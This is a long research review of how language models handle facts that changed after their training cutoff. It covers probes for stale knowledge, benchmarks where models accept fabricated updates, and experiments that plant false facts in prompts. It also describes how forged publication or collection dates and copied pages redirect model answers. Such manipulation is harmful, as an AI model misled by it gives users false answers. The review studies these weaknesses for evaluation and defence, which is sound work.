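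The researchers trained a linear probe on each model's activations to separate drifted facts from the rest. They report its accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random drifted case above a random undrifted one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). In the uncontrolled test, the probes scored 0.94 to 0.98. But each question names a year, and a fact can only drift if that year is after the cutoff, so a probe could score well just by detecting the date.

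Elbadry and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only questions about years after the cutoff year. The probes now scored 0.83 to 0.95, lower than before but still far above methods based on uncertainty or on a general sense of correctness, which averaged 0.49 to 0.57. A second probe separated stale recall from confabulation with scores of 0.89 to 0.99, so the activations also differ between naming a real former coach and naming a made-up one.

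A model's weights can't contain evidence of a handover that happened after its training data ended, so the probe must rely on things that make a handover likely, such as the type of post, the time since the cutoff or how long the last known holder had served. Even within the controlled test, a question about 2026 is more likely than one about 2024 to involve a new coach. The probe may have found something close to the *p* of the earlier formula, an estimate of the chance that a fact has changed. That estimate would be useful, but the probe learned to make it from Wikidata's answers, so its scores don't show that the model makes the estimate unaided.

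The researchers believe that another experiment rules out explanations of this kind. They took handovers that fell between the cutoffs of two models, gave both models identical prompts, and compared the scores from each model's own probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the one with the earlier cutoff had the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. This test is less conclusive than it seems, because each probe learned from labels that depended on its own model's cutoff. Two probes that had learned only which years and posts were risky for their models could also have produced opposite scores from the same prompt. A stronger test would compare changed and unchanged facts about the same year and type of post.

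The models' answers seem to depend little on whatever the probe detects. Removing the corresponding direction from Llama-2's activations changed none of 300 answers and fewer than one in ten answers from Mistral and Llama-3.1.

### Newer facts that lose to older ones

A model can give an outdated answer even when the change happened before its cutoff and the training data covered it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *parametric temporal conflict* for cases where a model's weights hold both the old fact and its replacement, and the model favours the old one. This conflict is a natural consequence of old and new facts coexisting in the weights, which *The Future of Facts* produced with invented facts and which happens here with real ones.

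Hossain and colleagues used Wikidata to collect 8,746 handovers from 2010 to 2024 among heads of state and government, chief executives, head coaches and chairpersons. They tested four base models, which had not been trained as chatbots. For each handover, they compared the probabilities the model gave the old and new names, first after a plain question ("Who is the ... of ...?") and then after one that specified a date within the new holder's term ("As of ..., who was ...?"). A handover counted as a conflict only if the model preferred the old name after the plain question and the new name after the dated one.

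A filter then excludes cases in which the model may never have learned the new name. It keeps a handover only if the model gives the new name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (about a 5% probability) after the dated question. This is a lenient standard for knowing a name, but only 28% of the smallest model's records passed, compared with 66% for Llama-3.1-8B. Loosening or tightening the threshold by half a unit didn't change the order of the models.

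Among the handovers that passed the filter, the rate of conflict was 0.041 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 0.071 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.085 for Mistral-7B and 0.103 for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger models had higher rates, but they also differ in developer, training data and cutoff, so size may not be the reason. Before filtering, all four preferred the old name in 53% to 54% of records. That is barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the records probably include many people about whom the models had learned little. The filtered rate is therefore the better measure of how often a model has learned the newer fact but still prefers the old one, and it is fairly low.

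When a date came before the plain question, the smallest model preferred the newer name in 61% of conflicts, and the other three did so in 78% to 81%. Telling the models to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked much less well, with 42% for the smallest and 15% to 28% for the rest. A specific year apparently helps a model more than a request to be current, perhaps because its training text contains many sentences that link a name to a year.

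However, the date prefix's success is partly built into the definition of a conflict, because a case counted as one only if a dated question had already made the model favour the newer name. The 61% to 81% figure shows that the effect usually persists when the wording changes, but it covers only conflicts that the researchers had already identified using the right answers. When they trained a probe to find conflicts and tested it on places and organisations that were not in its training examples, its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, and at the main threshold it caught 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

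The same study offers some evidence that the preference for the old name has a particular location in the network. Copying the activations at a single layer from the dated question into the plain one reversed the preference in 72% to 85% of cases. Adding only the average difference between the two sets of activations reversed it in 29% to 62% of cases, while a random change of equal size reversed it in 18% to 31%. The last two figures were close for Mistral (29% and 24%), so the evidence for a specific direction is weakest there.

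All of these figures come from comparing the scores of two names that the researchers supplied. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text that named nobody, and no intervention consistently produced the newer name. Chat models might do better, but Hossain and colleagues left them out because chat training would obscure what the weights had stored.

A date in the prompt also can't supply facts that were missing from the training data. It may help a model whose training data covers Soto's move to the Mets but which still answers "the Padres" by default. A model trained before the move has to get his new team from a document.

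## What models do when a document says a fact has changed

The tests in MuLan and DynamicQA replaced remembered facts with invented answers, so they can't show how models respond to a change that really happened after their training cutoff. Wallat and colleagues built their dataset, WikiRecentChanges, partly to test this. It covers real changes from 2025 as well as facts that stayed the same, and it supplies a true and a false paragraph for each, so researchers can measure how often the same models accept false claims and reject true ones.

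### A dataset of changes from 2025

The researchers started from a 3 December 2025 copy of Wikidata. They chose 27 kinds of fact that can change, such as a player's team, and 18 that they considered stable, such as a person's father. A changeable fact entered the dataset only if Wikidata gave it a start date or event date in 2025. Comparing copies of Wikidata from different years would also have found changes, but many would have been corrections or additions to old entries rather than recent events. DynamicQA's edit counts have the same weakness. The final dataset has 2,350 updated facts, 850 of them about sports teams, and 2,381 stable ones.

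The language model Qwen-3-14B wrote all the paragraphs. For a true paragraph, it condensed the subject's Wikipedia page into a few sentences, so that true and false documents would have the same length and style. Its false paragraphs each gave a wrong answer, as in the White Sox example. Similarly, Wikidata lists the footballer Gianluca Gaetano at Cagliari, but the false paragraph says he moved from Napoli to Atalanta in July 2025.

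False paragraphs about stable facts contradict the accepted answer without claiming that it changed. Wikidata lists Bert Folkard as Australian, but the false paragraph describes him as a New Zealand scientist who grew up in Wellington. It doesn't suggest that his citizenship changed, so accepting it would mean that a model's earlier answer of Australian had always been wrong. The dataset's comparison is therefore between false claims of change and false corrections.

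Some of the false paragraphs contain errors that a careful reader could catch. The one about Gaetano credits him with helping Atalanta win the Italian league title in the 2025–26 season, which would not end for months when the researchers built the dataset. They checked 50 false paragraphs by hand and found that each one implied its intended answer, but this check would not have caught an impossible date.

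The division into stable and updated facts is also rough. The stable group includes 650 facts about political party, religion or citizenship, all of which a person can change. When asked which answers could change, Qwen-3-14B picked 32% of the stable facts and 85% of the updated ones. The updated group includes 441 facts about awards, and a new award doesn't replace an old one, so the model may have no outdated answer for the document to contradict.

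### What the models know without a document

Wallat and colleagues tested eight openly available models, including six reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini has a cutoff of March 2025, and the others have cutoffs in 2024 or earlier. A smaller language model graded each answer on whether it meant the same as the reference answer, and it agreed with a human on about 96% of a sample of 50.

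Without a document to consult, the models gave the current answer for 4.4% to 11.5% of the updated facts and 33.9% to 57.0% of the stable ones. Phi-4-mini scored lowest on the updated facts despite its later training cutoff, so a few extra months of training data seem to have made little difference.

These scores show that the models rarely know the new answer, but the models may not remember the old one either. Elbadry and colleagues found that a small model often names someone who never held the post. In many of the cases that follow, the document may therefore be contradicting a guess rather than a remembered fact.

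### Accepting true and false documents

Each model then answered the same questions with a paragraph attached. The prompt told the model to judge whether the paragraph deserved trust and included the instruction "Do not default to using the context just because it's provided." The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model gave the document's answer. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without a document.

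| Model | Updated fact, true document | Updated fact, false document | Stable fact, false document | Stable fact the model knew, false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.0 | 91.9 | 95.1 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5 | 86.1 | 91.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
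| Phi-4-mini | 68.0 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 44.7 | 58.6 | 38.2 |

A model that used mutability well would accept most true updates and reject most false claims about stable facts. Qwen-3-8B accepted 80.5% of true updates, such as a transfer, and 87.2% of false claims about stable facts, such as a birthplace. GPT-OSS-120B did better, accepting 63.7% of the true updates and 57.8% of the false claims. However, the difference is only six percentage points, and the model failed to accept more than a third of the true updates.

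The larger models are less likely to accept a document when they already know the answer, although Wallat and colleagues concluded that prior knowledge has little effect. Their conclusion does hold for Gemma and the DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 43.0% of false claims about stable facts it knew and 77.4% of those about facts it had got wrong by itself. Its overall rate of 57.8% hides this difference because it includes many questions that the model had got wrong by itself.

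The results for updated facts with false documents matter most here because they measure how often models accept fabricated updates. They are in an appendix, and most of the paper concentrates on the other two combinations. Six of the eight models accepted fabricated updates more often than genuine ones. GPT-OSS-120B accepted both at nearly the same rate (60.6% and 63.7%), and only GPT-OSS-20B favoured the true documents by as much as seven points.

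The paper's method section sets this combination aside on the grounds that the false document and the model's memory agree. That can happen. In one of the paper's examples, the false paragraph puts Soto back at the Padres after a trade in early 2025, which would match the memory of a model that still has him as a Padre. But if most of the false paragraphs repeated what the model remembered, the answers that followed them would also match its closed-book answers. Qwen-3-8B followed the false paragraph 86.2% of the time, but its answer matched its closed-book answer only 11.4% of the time. Most of the false paragraphs must therefore have differed from what it remembered, as the paragraph about the White Sox did.

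The eight models differ widely in how readily they believe a document, but all are close to chance at telling genuine updates from fabricated ones. If a model can't tell them apart, the share of genuine updates it misses and the share of fabricated ones it accepts add up to 100%. For these models, the sums run from 93% to 109%. Qwen-3-8B missed 19.5% of the genuine updates and accepted 86.2% of the fabricated ones, while GPT-OSS-20B missed 48.5% and accepted 44.7%.

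The sums above 100% are more likely to come from questions with several right answers than from models finding falsehoods more convincing than truths. A model asked which award a person received could correctly name an older one, and the grading would count that as missing the update. When GPT-OSS-120B missed a true update, it didn't always repeat its earlier answer. On true updates, 63.7% of its answers matched the new fact and 19.1% matched the answer it had given without a document, which leaves at least 17% that matched neither.

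When given a false paragraph about an updated fact, the models gave the correct current answer only 3.4% to 6.7% of the time, since they had no way of knowing it. Rejecting a false update therefore rarely led to a correct answer, so a benchmark that scored only correct answers would reward a model for believing every document.

### Noticing a conflict, judging mutability and acting on it

To find out where the reasoning fails, Wallat and colleagues looked at what the models wrote before answering. They separated three abilities the task requires: noticing that the document disagrees with the model's memory, recognising whether the fact is the kind that changes, and using that recognition to accept or reject the document. Qwen-3-14B checked 2,000 pieces of reasoning from each of two models, 1,000 about stable facts with false documents and 1,000 about updated facts with true ones. The table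 gives the percentage that showed each ability.

| What the reasoning shows | Qwen-3-8B, stable and false | Qwen-3-8B, updated and true | GPT-OSS-120B, stable and false | GPT-OSS-120B, updated and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a conflict with memory | 16.8 | 10.2 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| Considers whether the fact can change | 16.9 | 29.4 | 79.0 | 90.9 |
| Uses this to accept or reject the document | 3.1 | 25.3 | 3.5 | 62.9 |

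The researchers chose the stable questions so that each model knew the answer to exactly half of them. A model that always noticed when a document contradicted something it knew would therefore score at least 50% in the top row. GPT-OSS-120B came close, while Qwen-3-8B noticed only about a third as many conflicts as it should have. The researchers conclude that small models fail mainly at noticing the conflict, and larger ones at acting on conflicts they have noticed.

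That conclusion holds better for stable facts than for updated ones. With updated facts, GPT-OSS-120B considered mutability in 90.9% of cases and used it in 62.9%. With stable facts, it considered mutability in 79.0% of cases but used it in only 3.5%. The model apparently noted that this kind of fact doesn't change, then adopted the document's version anyway.

Accepting the document is sometimes reasonable. If a birthplace can't change, the document and the model's memory can't both be right, but either could be wrong. A model that is unsure where an obscure poet was born has no strong reason to prefer its own guess, and the model had answered half of the stable questions wrongly. On the other half, its memory was correct and the fact could not have changed, so it should have rejected the document. A rejection rate of 3.5% is far too low to cover those cases.

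The three abilities also don't form a strict sequence. GPT-OSS-120B used mutability to settle 62.9% of the updated cases but noticed a conflict in only 19.6%. A model can reason that a player may have moved since its cutoff without recalling his old team. The judge also counted a conflict only when the reasoning mentioned one.

These percentages depend on the prompt. In a separate count with the ordinary prompt, 20.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers to updated questions with true documents included reasoning about change. When the prompt asked the model to consider whether the answer changes over time, the share was 60.6%. The 62.9% figure is much closer to 60.6%, so it probably describes models given this hint. Without the hint, both models would reason about change less often.

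The written reasoning also may not cause the answer. Wallat and colleagues cite other evidence that models' written reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation behind their answers. OLMo-3-7B's results give some reason to suspect this here. Under the ordinary prompt, it discussed mutability in about 35% of its answers to updated questions, the highest share of any model, but it accepted true updates no more often than Qwen-3-8B, which discussed mutability in only 13%.

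Reasoning about change was equally common whether the document was true or false. GPT-OSS-120B did it for 20.0% of true updates and 20.1% of false ones. The rates match because the same reasoning can support either kind of update. For example, GPT-OSS-20B was given a paragraph that placed the footballer Adriano Grimaldi at 1. FC Nürnberg in 2025. The model wrote that its knowledge ended in June 2024, that the claim was about a later date, and that it had nothing else to check it against, then accepted the claim as plausible. This reasoning about whether the fact could have changed is sound, but it would be equally sound if the transfer were invented.

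### Telling a model the date

Wallat and colleagues also tried adding two sentences to the prompt, one giving today's date and the other the model's cutoff. Another version kept these dates and also asked the model to pay special attention to whether the answer would change over time, and to accept or reject the document on that basis. The table shows how often three of the models gave the document's answer, in percent.

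| Model | Document | Ordinary prompt | With dates | With dates and a request to consider change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | True, about an updated fact | 51.5 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | False, about an updated fact | 44.7 | 54.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | False, about a stable fact | 58.6 | 59.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | True, about an updated fact | 63.7 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | False, about an updated fact | 60.6 | 65.5 | 74.1 |
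| GPT-OSS-120B | False, about a stable fact | 57.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | True, about an updated fact | 80.5 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B | False, about an updated fact | 86.2 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | False, about a stable fact | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.2 |

The prompts raised GPT-OSS-20B's acceptance of true updates from about half to 71.6%. They did not make the models any better at rejecting false claims about stable facts, and GPT-OSS-20B accepted about four percentage points more of those claims.

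The same prompts also made the models accept more fabricated updates. GPT-OSS-20B's acceptance rose by 20.1 points for genuine updates and 24.2 points for fabricated ones. After both additions, its acceptance rates for true and false updates differed by less than three points, and GPT-OSS-120B's differed by 0.4 points. The prompts led the models to treat facts of this kind as likely to have changed, which made them more likely to accept a reported transfer whether it was real or invented.

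The dates alone may have helped slightly. With them, GPT-OSS-20B's preference for true updates grew from 6.8 points to 9.8, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 3.1 to 5.1. Adding the request to consider change nearly erased both preferences. A possible reason for the gains is that a model that knows the date can spot errors such as a league title awarded before the season has finished. But each figure comes from a single run, so a gain of two or three points is weak evidence.

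With both additions, the DeepSeek model accepted fewer updates, whether true (down from 83.2% to 79.5%) or false (down from 88.9% to 83.4%). OLMo-3-7B accepted 78.5% of true updates, the same share as without the additions. None of the six reasoning models accepted more true updates and fewer false ones with the full prompt.

Two smaller experiments suggest that models account only loosely for how time affects their knowledge. In one, the researchers moved today's date and the dates in the paragraph forward by one, five or ten years and counted how often Qwen-3-8B reasoned about change. It did so slightly less often after one year and more often after five or ten. The chance that a fact has changed only grows with time, so the dip at one year isn't justified, though the researchers describe it as minor.

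In the other experiment, the prompt stated the year of the document. Calling it a 2023 document raised the share of Qwen-3-8B's answers that reasoned about change from 20.5% to 27.0%, perhaps because the document then seemed out of date. Calling it a 2025 document lowered the share to 11.1%, perhaps because a document newer than the model's own knowledge leaves less to reason about. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern, with 28.1% when no year was given, 35.6% for 2023 and 20.2% for 2025. These figures count reasoning only, so they don't show whether the models accepted the documents more often.

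### False changes and plain falsehoods

An earlier benchmark, *ConflictBank*, tested whether models accept a claim about time more readily than an ordinary falsehood. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took facts from Wikidata and replaced the answer in each with another of the same type. The *misinformation* version made no other change. The *temporal* version also added a future period, as in the claim that Elon Musk is the chief executive of Google in 2035. A third version attached the false answer to a different person or thing with the same name. A language model then wrote supporting text in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report.

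The researchers tested twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using only those that a model could answer correctly both with and without a supporting document. They measured how strongly each model kept to its memory with the *memorization ratio*,

*M* = *O*/(*O* + *C*),

where *O* is the share of answers that match the original fact and *C* the share that match the false document. When a model saw only the false document, *M* was below 50% for every model. For Llama-2-70B it was 9.45% for misinformation and 7.77% for temporal conflicts, and the other models also kept to their memory less in temporal cases. Su and colleagues suggest that a claim which could reasonably be true confuses a model more than a plain error.

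WikiRecentChanges agrees with ConflictBank when its stable facts are limited, as ConflictBank's were, to those a model knew without the document. Seven of its eight models then accepted false updates more often than false claims about stable facts. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 60.6% against 43.0%, and Llama-3.3-70B, at 84.6% against 68.0%. Without that limit, most of the models accepted false claims about stable facts more often. Presenting a falsehood as a recent change therefore seems to make models that know the subject more likely to accept it, although this isn't necessary for the smallest models, which accept nearly everything.

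However, ConflictBank's temporal claims don't represent real updates well. A claim about 2035 doesn't contradict what is true today, so a model asked who runs Google now should keep its answer even if it treats the document as true. The benchmark also contains no real updates, so a model that rejected every document would appear to perform perfectly.

The future dates also help explain why making the questions more specific changed the models' answers so much. When models saw one document that matched their memory and another that contradicted it, most stayed with their memory. The researchers then added a year to questions about temporal conflicts and a description of the subject to questions about shared names, and Llama-3-70B's ratio of memory-based answers dropped from 67.52% to 8.31%. Su and colleagues take this to mean that models trust more detailed text. But only one document answers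 a question about 2035, so choosing its answer mostly requires reading the question correctly.

### Model size and documents that disagree

It is unclear whether larger models are more likely to keep their stored answers. In ConflictBank, when one document supported the stored answer and another opposed it, larger models in the same family gave the stored answer less often. The average rate fell by 5.12% from Llama-2-7B to the 13B model and by a further 6.37% from the 13B to the 70B model. Document order also affected the larger models more. When the false document came last, nearest the question, the 7B model gave the stored answer 56.44% of the time and the 70B model 38.97%.

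Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, describe the opposite pattern. Citing two earlier studies, they say that models, especially larger ones, fall back on what they remember when the context contains both supporting and conflicting evidence. They did not test this themselves, but they see it as a particular danger for facts that change, because what the model remembers may be out of date.

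Their own experiments use documents that are all true but describe different times. Each question in the first dataset, *Temporal Wiki*, is about a particular year. For example, a question about which team LeBron James played for in 2014 comes with an old version of his Wikipedia page. One setting uses a version from just after that year, and another uses the latest version available, which covers more of his later career. Both versions contain the right answer, along with answers that were right in other years.

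Of the questions Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without any document, it got 17% wrong when given the page from just after the relevant year and 24% wrong when given the latest page. The results were similar for the smaller models. An accurate document can thus cause errors if it mentions several answers and the model picks one from the wrong year.

The results only weakly support the idea that larger models rely more on memory. Among the questions a model had answered wrongly without a page, Llama 3.1 70B was still wrong on 35% after reading the page from just after the year, compared with 31% for Llama 3 8B and 30% for Mistral 7B. But a larger model knows more, so the questions it gets wrong are probably harder. Across all questions, both Llama models answered about 76% correctly with the full page, although the 70B model had scored 62% without it and the 8B model 43%.

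The second dataset, *Unified Clark*, joins all the dated news articles about a person or organisation into one long text and asks for every answer over time, such as all the teams a player has been on. Özer and Yıldız instructed the models to use only the documents, so the results show how hard the reading is, but not whether models fall back on memory. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.43 with the whole text and 0.68 when software passed it only the most relevant pieces. It scored 0.76 when it first turned the articles into a list of dated facts and then answered from that list. GPT-4o mini scored 0.47 with the whole text, 0.48 with the selected pieces and 0.69 with the list.

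WikiRecentChanges also suggests that size alone doesn't determine how often a model holds to its memory. GPT-OSS-120B did so more often than the small models, but GPT-OSS-20B rejected more documents than Llama-3.3-70B, which is several times larger and accepted 84.6% of fabricated updates. The two GPT-OSS models come from the same developer and probably had similar training, which may explain why they rejected more documents better than size does.

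### Whether the answer or the belief changes

A model that answers "the Chicago White Sox" may have come to believe it or may only be repeating the document. The WikiRecentChanges scores don't show which, because the grader compared only the model's answer of a couple of words with the reference, ignoring the short rationale the model also gave. GPT-OSS-20B's rationale for placing Grimaldi at Nürnberg was that the context gave this as his club and that it was likely accurate for 2025, so a reader who saw the rationale would know where the claim came from.

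Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model accepts a false fact stated in its prompt. They had another model write 20 versions of a *system prompt*, the text a developer places before the conversation, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one for each fact. With these prompts, Llama 3.3 70B used most of the false facts in practical work. For instance, a model prompted to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might write code for an oven with the wrong temperature.

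The model's apparent belief in the false fact was weak. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, it often gave the true answer. It also often conceded in a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. The original fact was evidently still available to the model while it was giving the false one.

Evidence from inside the model is less clear. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false general knowledge, and it classed most of the falsehoods stated in the prompt as true and most of the facts they replaced as false. Such a probe may be detecting that a statement is true according to the prompt. A stricter probe, which they trained in a smaller model on examples of such falsehoods, could tell most of them from real knowledge. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods, since the probe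 may have picked up a side effect of how they were introduced.

This test doesn't work very well for claims that a fact has changed. A model that has read a false birthplace still has the right one in its weights, and a challenge can bring it out. But a model that has read that Soto joined the White Sox has no knowledge about 2025 that contradicts the claim. If it goes back to "the Padres" when the user asks whether it is sure, it is returning to older information that the false document never disputed, so the reversal doesn't show that the model knew the claim was false.

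The study did include some false facts dated after the model's cutoff, and they show that a model's agreement with such claims means little. Many of them denied surprising events that had occurred, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the model already tended to agree with them before it saw any prompt. When the researchers asked it openly about such events without a prompt, it declined to answer about half the time because they were after its cutoff.

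Another way to tell whether a model believes its answer is to check what source it gives for the information. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put a false fact in a marked part of Qwen3-8B's system prompt and asked questions that depended on it. A language model judged whether each response acted on the fact, and whether the response or its written reasoning named the prompt as the source. On practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough estimates, the untrained model almost always named the prompt when it accepted the false fact. In a separate test with 80 facts, it accepted the fact in 30% of all responses and did so without naming the source in 8%, so it presented the fact as its own knowledge in about a quarter of the responses that accepted it.

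The same researchers looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations. They used a tool that translates activations from the middle of the network into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The tool produced many more of these words from the untrained model's activations when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The untrained model was processing text from a different model that asserted the false fact, because it didn't treat the fact as true in its own answers. This suggests that when a false fact contradicts what a model has learned, the document changes what the model writes more than what it takes to be true.

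Sutradhar and Roger trained models to treat facts from the prompt as their own knowledge. After training, the models named the prompt as their source less often, but they were still least successful at presenting facts dated after the cutoff as their own. The researchers' explanation is that a model with no earlier knowledge of an event attributes it to the context. They did not test this separately, and they don't report a matching difference for the untrained model, which named its source for nearly everything.

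When a model can't check a claim that a fact has changed, it should name the source. "The article you attached reports that Soto has joined the White Sox" is true even if somebody invented the transfer, while "Soto plays for the White Sox" would then be false. WikiRecentChanges prompted models for an answer of only a couple of words, so even a model that had correctly identified its source could name it only in the rationale, which the grader ignored.

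## Publication dates and source labels as signals of truth

Wallat and colleagues gave each model one paragraph at a time, so it had no other document for comparison. A search engine returns many pages, most with a date and a web address. A search for Soto's team might return a 2023 profile that places him at the Padres, a 2025 report of his move to the Mets, and a page from an unfamiliar site. The date and address help a model choose between them, but a forger can put any date on a page, and an address helps only if the model can tell which sites are reliable.

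### How a date enters a search pipeline

Search software usually works in stages. A fast method, such as matching the words of the query, picks perhaps a hundred passages out of millions. A slower program called a *reranker*, which may be a language model, then ranks them. The top few go to the model that writes the answer, which can take in only a limited amount of text. The date can matter at the last two stages. The reranker may rank recent pages so high that older ones never reach the answering model, and the answering model may favour the later of two pages it receives.

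Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the Chinese search company Baidu, describe such a system in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*. They say traditional web search scores each page on relevance, authority, freshness and quality. The freshness score compares the page's age with how recent an answer the query seems to need. The authority score depends only on the type of website, such as a government or company site.

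Neither score involves checking whether a claim on the page still holds, and an article published this morning can repeat last year's roster. Readers may notice the outdated information in search results, but probably won't if they read only a generated answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a separate check on whether the information still applies at the time the question is about.

The answering model may also see very little of the page. Walters and colleagues found that models often answer from search-result snippets without opening the pages, and that these answers are more often outdated. A snippet contains little evidence about a claim, so the date and address beside it probably matter more.

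### The same passage with a newer date

Search engines reward fresh pages, though most updates to web pages are minor edits that reset the "last updated" date and leave the substance alone. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models used as rerankers also show *recency bias*, a preference for documents because of their later dates, whatever their contents.

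The researchers took 129 queries from two public test collections, built in 2021 and 2022, and had each model rank 100 passages per query. They then added a line with an invented publication date to the start of every passage, without changing the rest of the text. They dated the model's top-ranked passage 1 January 1926, the next one 1927, and so on to the hundredth, which they dated 2025. The same model then ranked the dated passages. A model that ignored the dates should keep roughly the same order, while one that put the newest passages first would reverse it.

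The table's top 10 and top 50 columns show how many years newer, on average, that part of the list became. The last column comes from a separate test on pairs of passages.

| Model | Top 10, 2021 | Top 10, 2022 | Top 50, 2021 | Top 50, 2022 | Pairwise choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.24 | 2.97 | 0.90 | 0.86 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.32 | 1.86 | 0.38 | 0.62 | not tested |
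| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.54 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.91 | 4.78 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.80 | 2.18 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.05 | 2.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 1.46 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 8.9% |

The average date in the upper half of the list became 0.3 to 1.25 years newer. Neighbouring passages were always exactly one year apart, so a shift of 1.25 years means that the passages in the upper half came, on average, from 1.25 places further down. That is a small change, although individual passages moved by as many as 95 places. Larger models usually shifted the dates less than smaller models from the same developer.

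These shifts are hard to interpret because the passages ranked highest at first had the oldest dates, so any passage that replaced them had a later one. A model that reordered the list without regard to dates would also have produced a positive shift, and the significance tests only compare the shift with zero. The study has no control in which every passage has the same date, which would have shown how much reordering happens anyway. The differences between models may therefore partly reflect how stable each model's rankings are.

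The pairwise test is better evidence. Fang and colleagues showed four open models two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant and asked which was more relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. The models switched to the passage dated 2025 in 8.9% to 25.2% of cases. Larger models did not always switch less often. For highly relevant passages, Llama 3 70B switched more often (29.6%) than Llama 3 8B (23.7%).

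Some of those switches could be sensible, because the newer of two equally relevant pages is the better choice when the question is about something that changes. The study doesn't separate such questions from questions about stable facts, so it can't show how often the preference was a mistake. It does show that a date can decide which passage a model prefers when the two are closely matched. A forger can create such a match by copying a good page and changing its date. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

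### The date when software fetched a page

Tools that collect web pages often record the date they fetched each page, which can differ from the date it was last edited. This *collection date* does not show how recent the contents are, because a tool can fetch an old copy today.

In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each labelled with its edit date and a collection date. One example asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for as of 16 July 2025.

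| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Last edited | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Team named on the page | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Collection dates, first arrangement | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection dates, swapped | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The right answer is the Bruins in both arrangements. But across 595 pages, swapping the two collection dates lowered the accuracy of five open models by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly switched to the older answer, which would mean wrongly rejecting a genuine update.

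The models seem to have favoured whichever version had a collection date matching the date in the question. Recency bias can't explain the result, because after the swap the newer version of the page had both the later collection date and the later edit date, so a model that preferred later dates would have named the Bruins. In a further test, the researchers set the older version's collection date to the date in the question and the newer version's to the day before. Accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points, and for three of the five models the fall was smaller than in the original test, even though the older version now had the later collection date.

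The models still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points on a separate set of 128 pages when told not to select by collection date, and explaining that the pages were archived versions didn't help either. The losses exceeded 92 points on records about invented companies and organisations. Memory can't have caused those errors, because the models had never encountered the companies. But the effect nearly disappeared when both collection dates were months away from the date in the question.

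Reasoning before answering reduced the loss for Qwen3.5-35B from 30.1 points to 11.1, but the reasoning model Nemotron-3-Nano still lost 51.8 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost only 0.4 to 2.3 points on the 128 pages, too little to distinguish from no effect. Oh and colleagues could not test these two models with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether reasoning explains their small losses.

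A system can also avoid the problem by giving the model only the latest version edited on or before the date in the question. On questions about the earlier of two dates, this raised the open models' accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with showing both versions without collection dates. The method works only if the software can identify two documents as versions of the same page, which it can't do for articles from two newspapers. It can also discard a later correction.

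### Where systems with search go wrong

In these experiments the model is given the documents. In a working system it also has to find them, so a wrong answer may come from a bad search or from bad reading. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a set of tools called TREK to separate search errors from reading errors.

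One study tested 13 models, with and without web search, on 144 English questions about fast-changing facts from three existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with search and 48.6% without. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% with search. Not all the questions concern events after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5.4's cutoff is 31 August 2025, and 91 of the 144 questions are about 2025, so it may have learned many of the answers in training.

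For each wrong answer, the tracing tool first checks whether the search returned the pages that contain the correct answer, or other pages with the same information. If it didn't, a language model judges whether the queries were reasonable. Poor queries and reasonable queries that returned the wrong pages count as separate kinds of failure.

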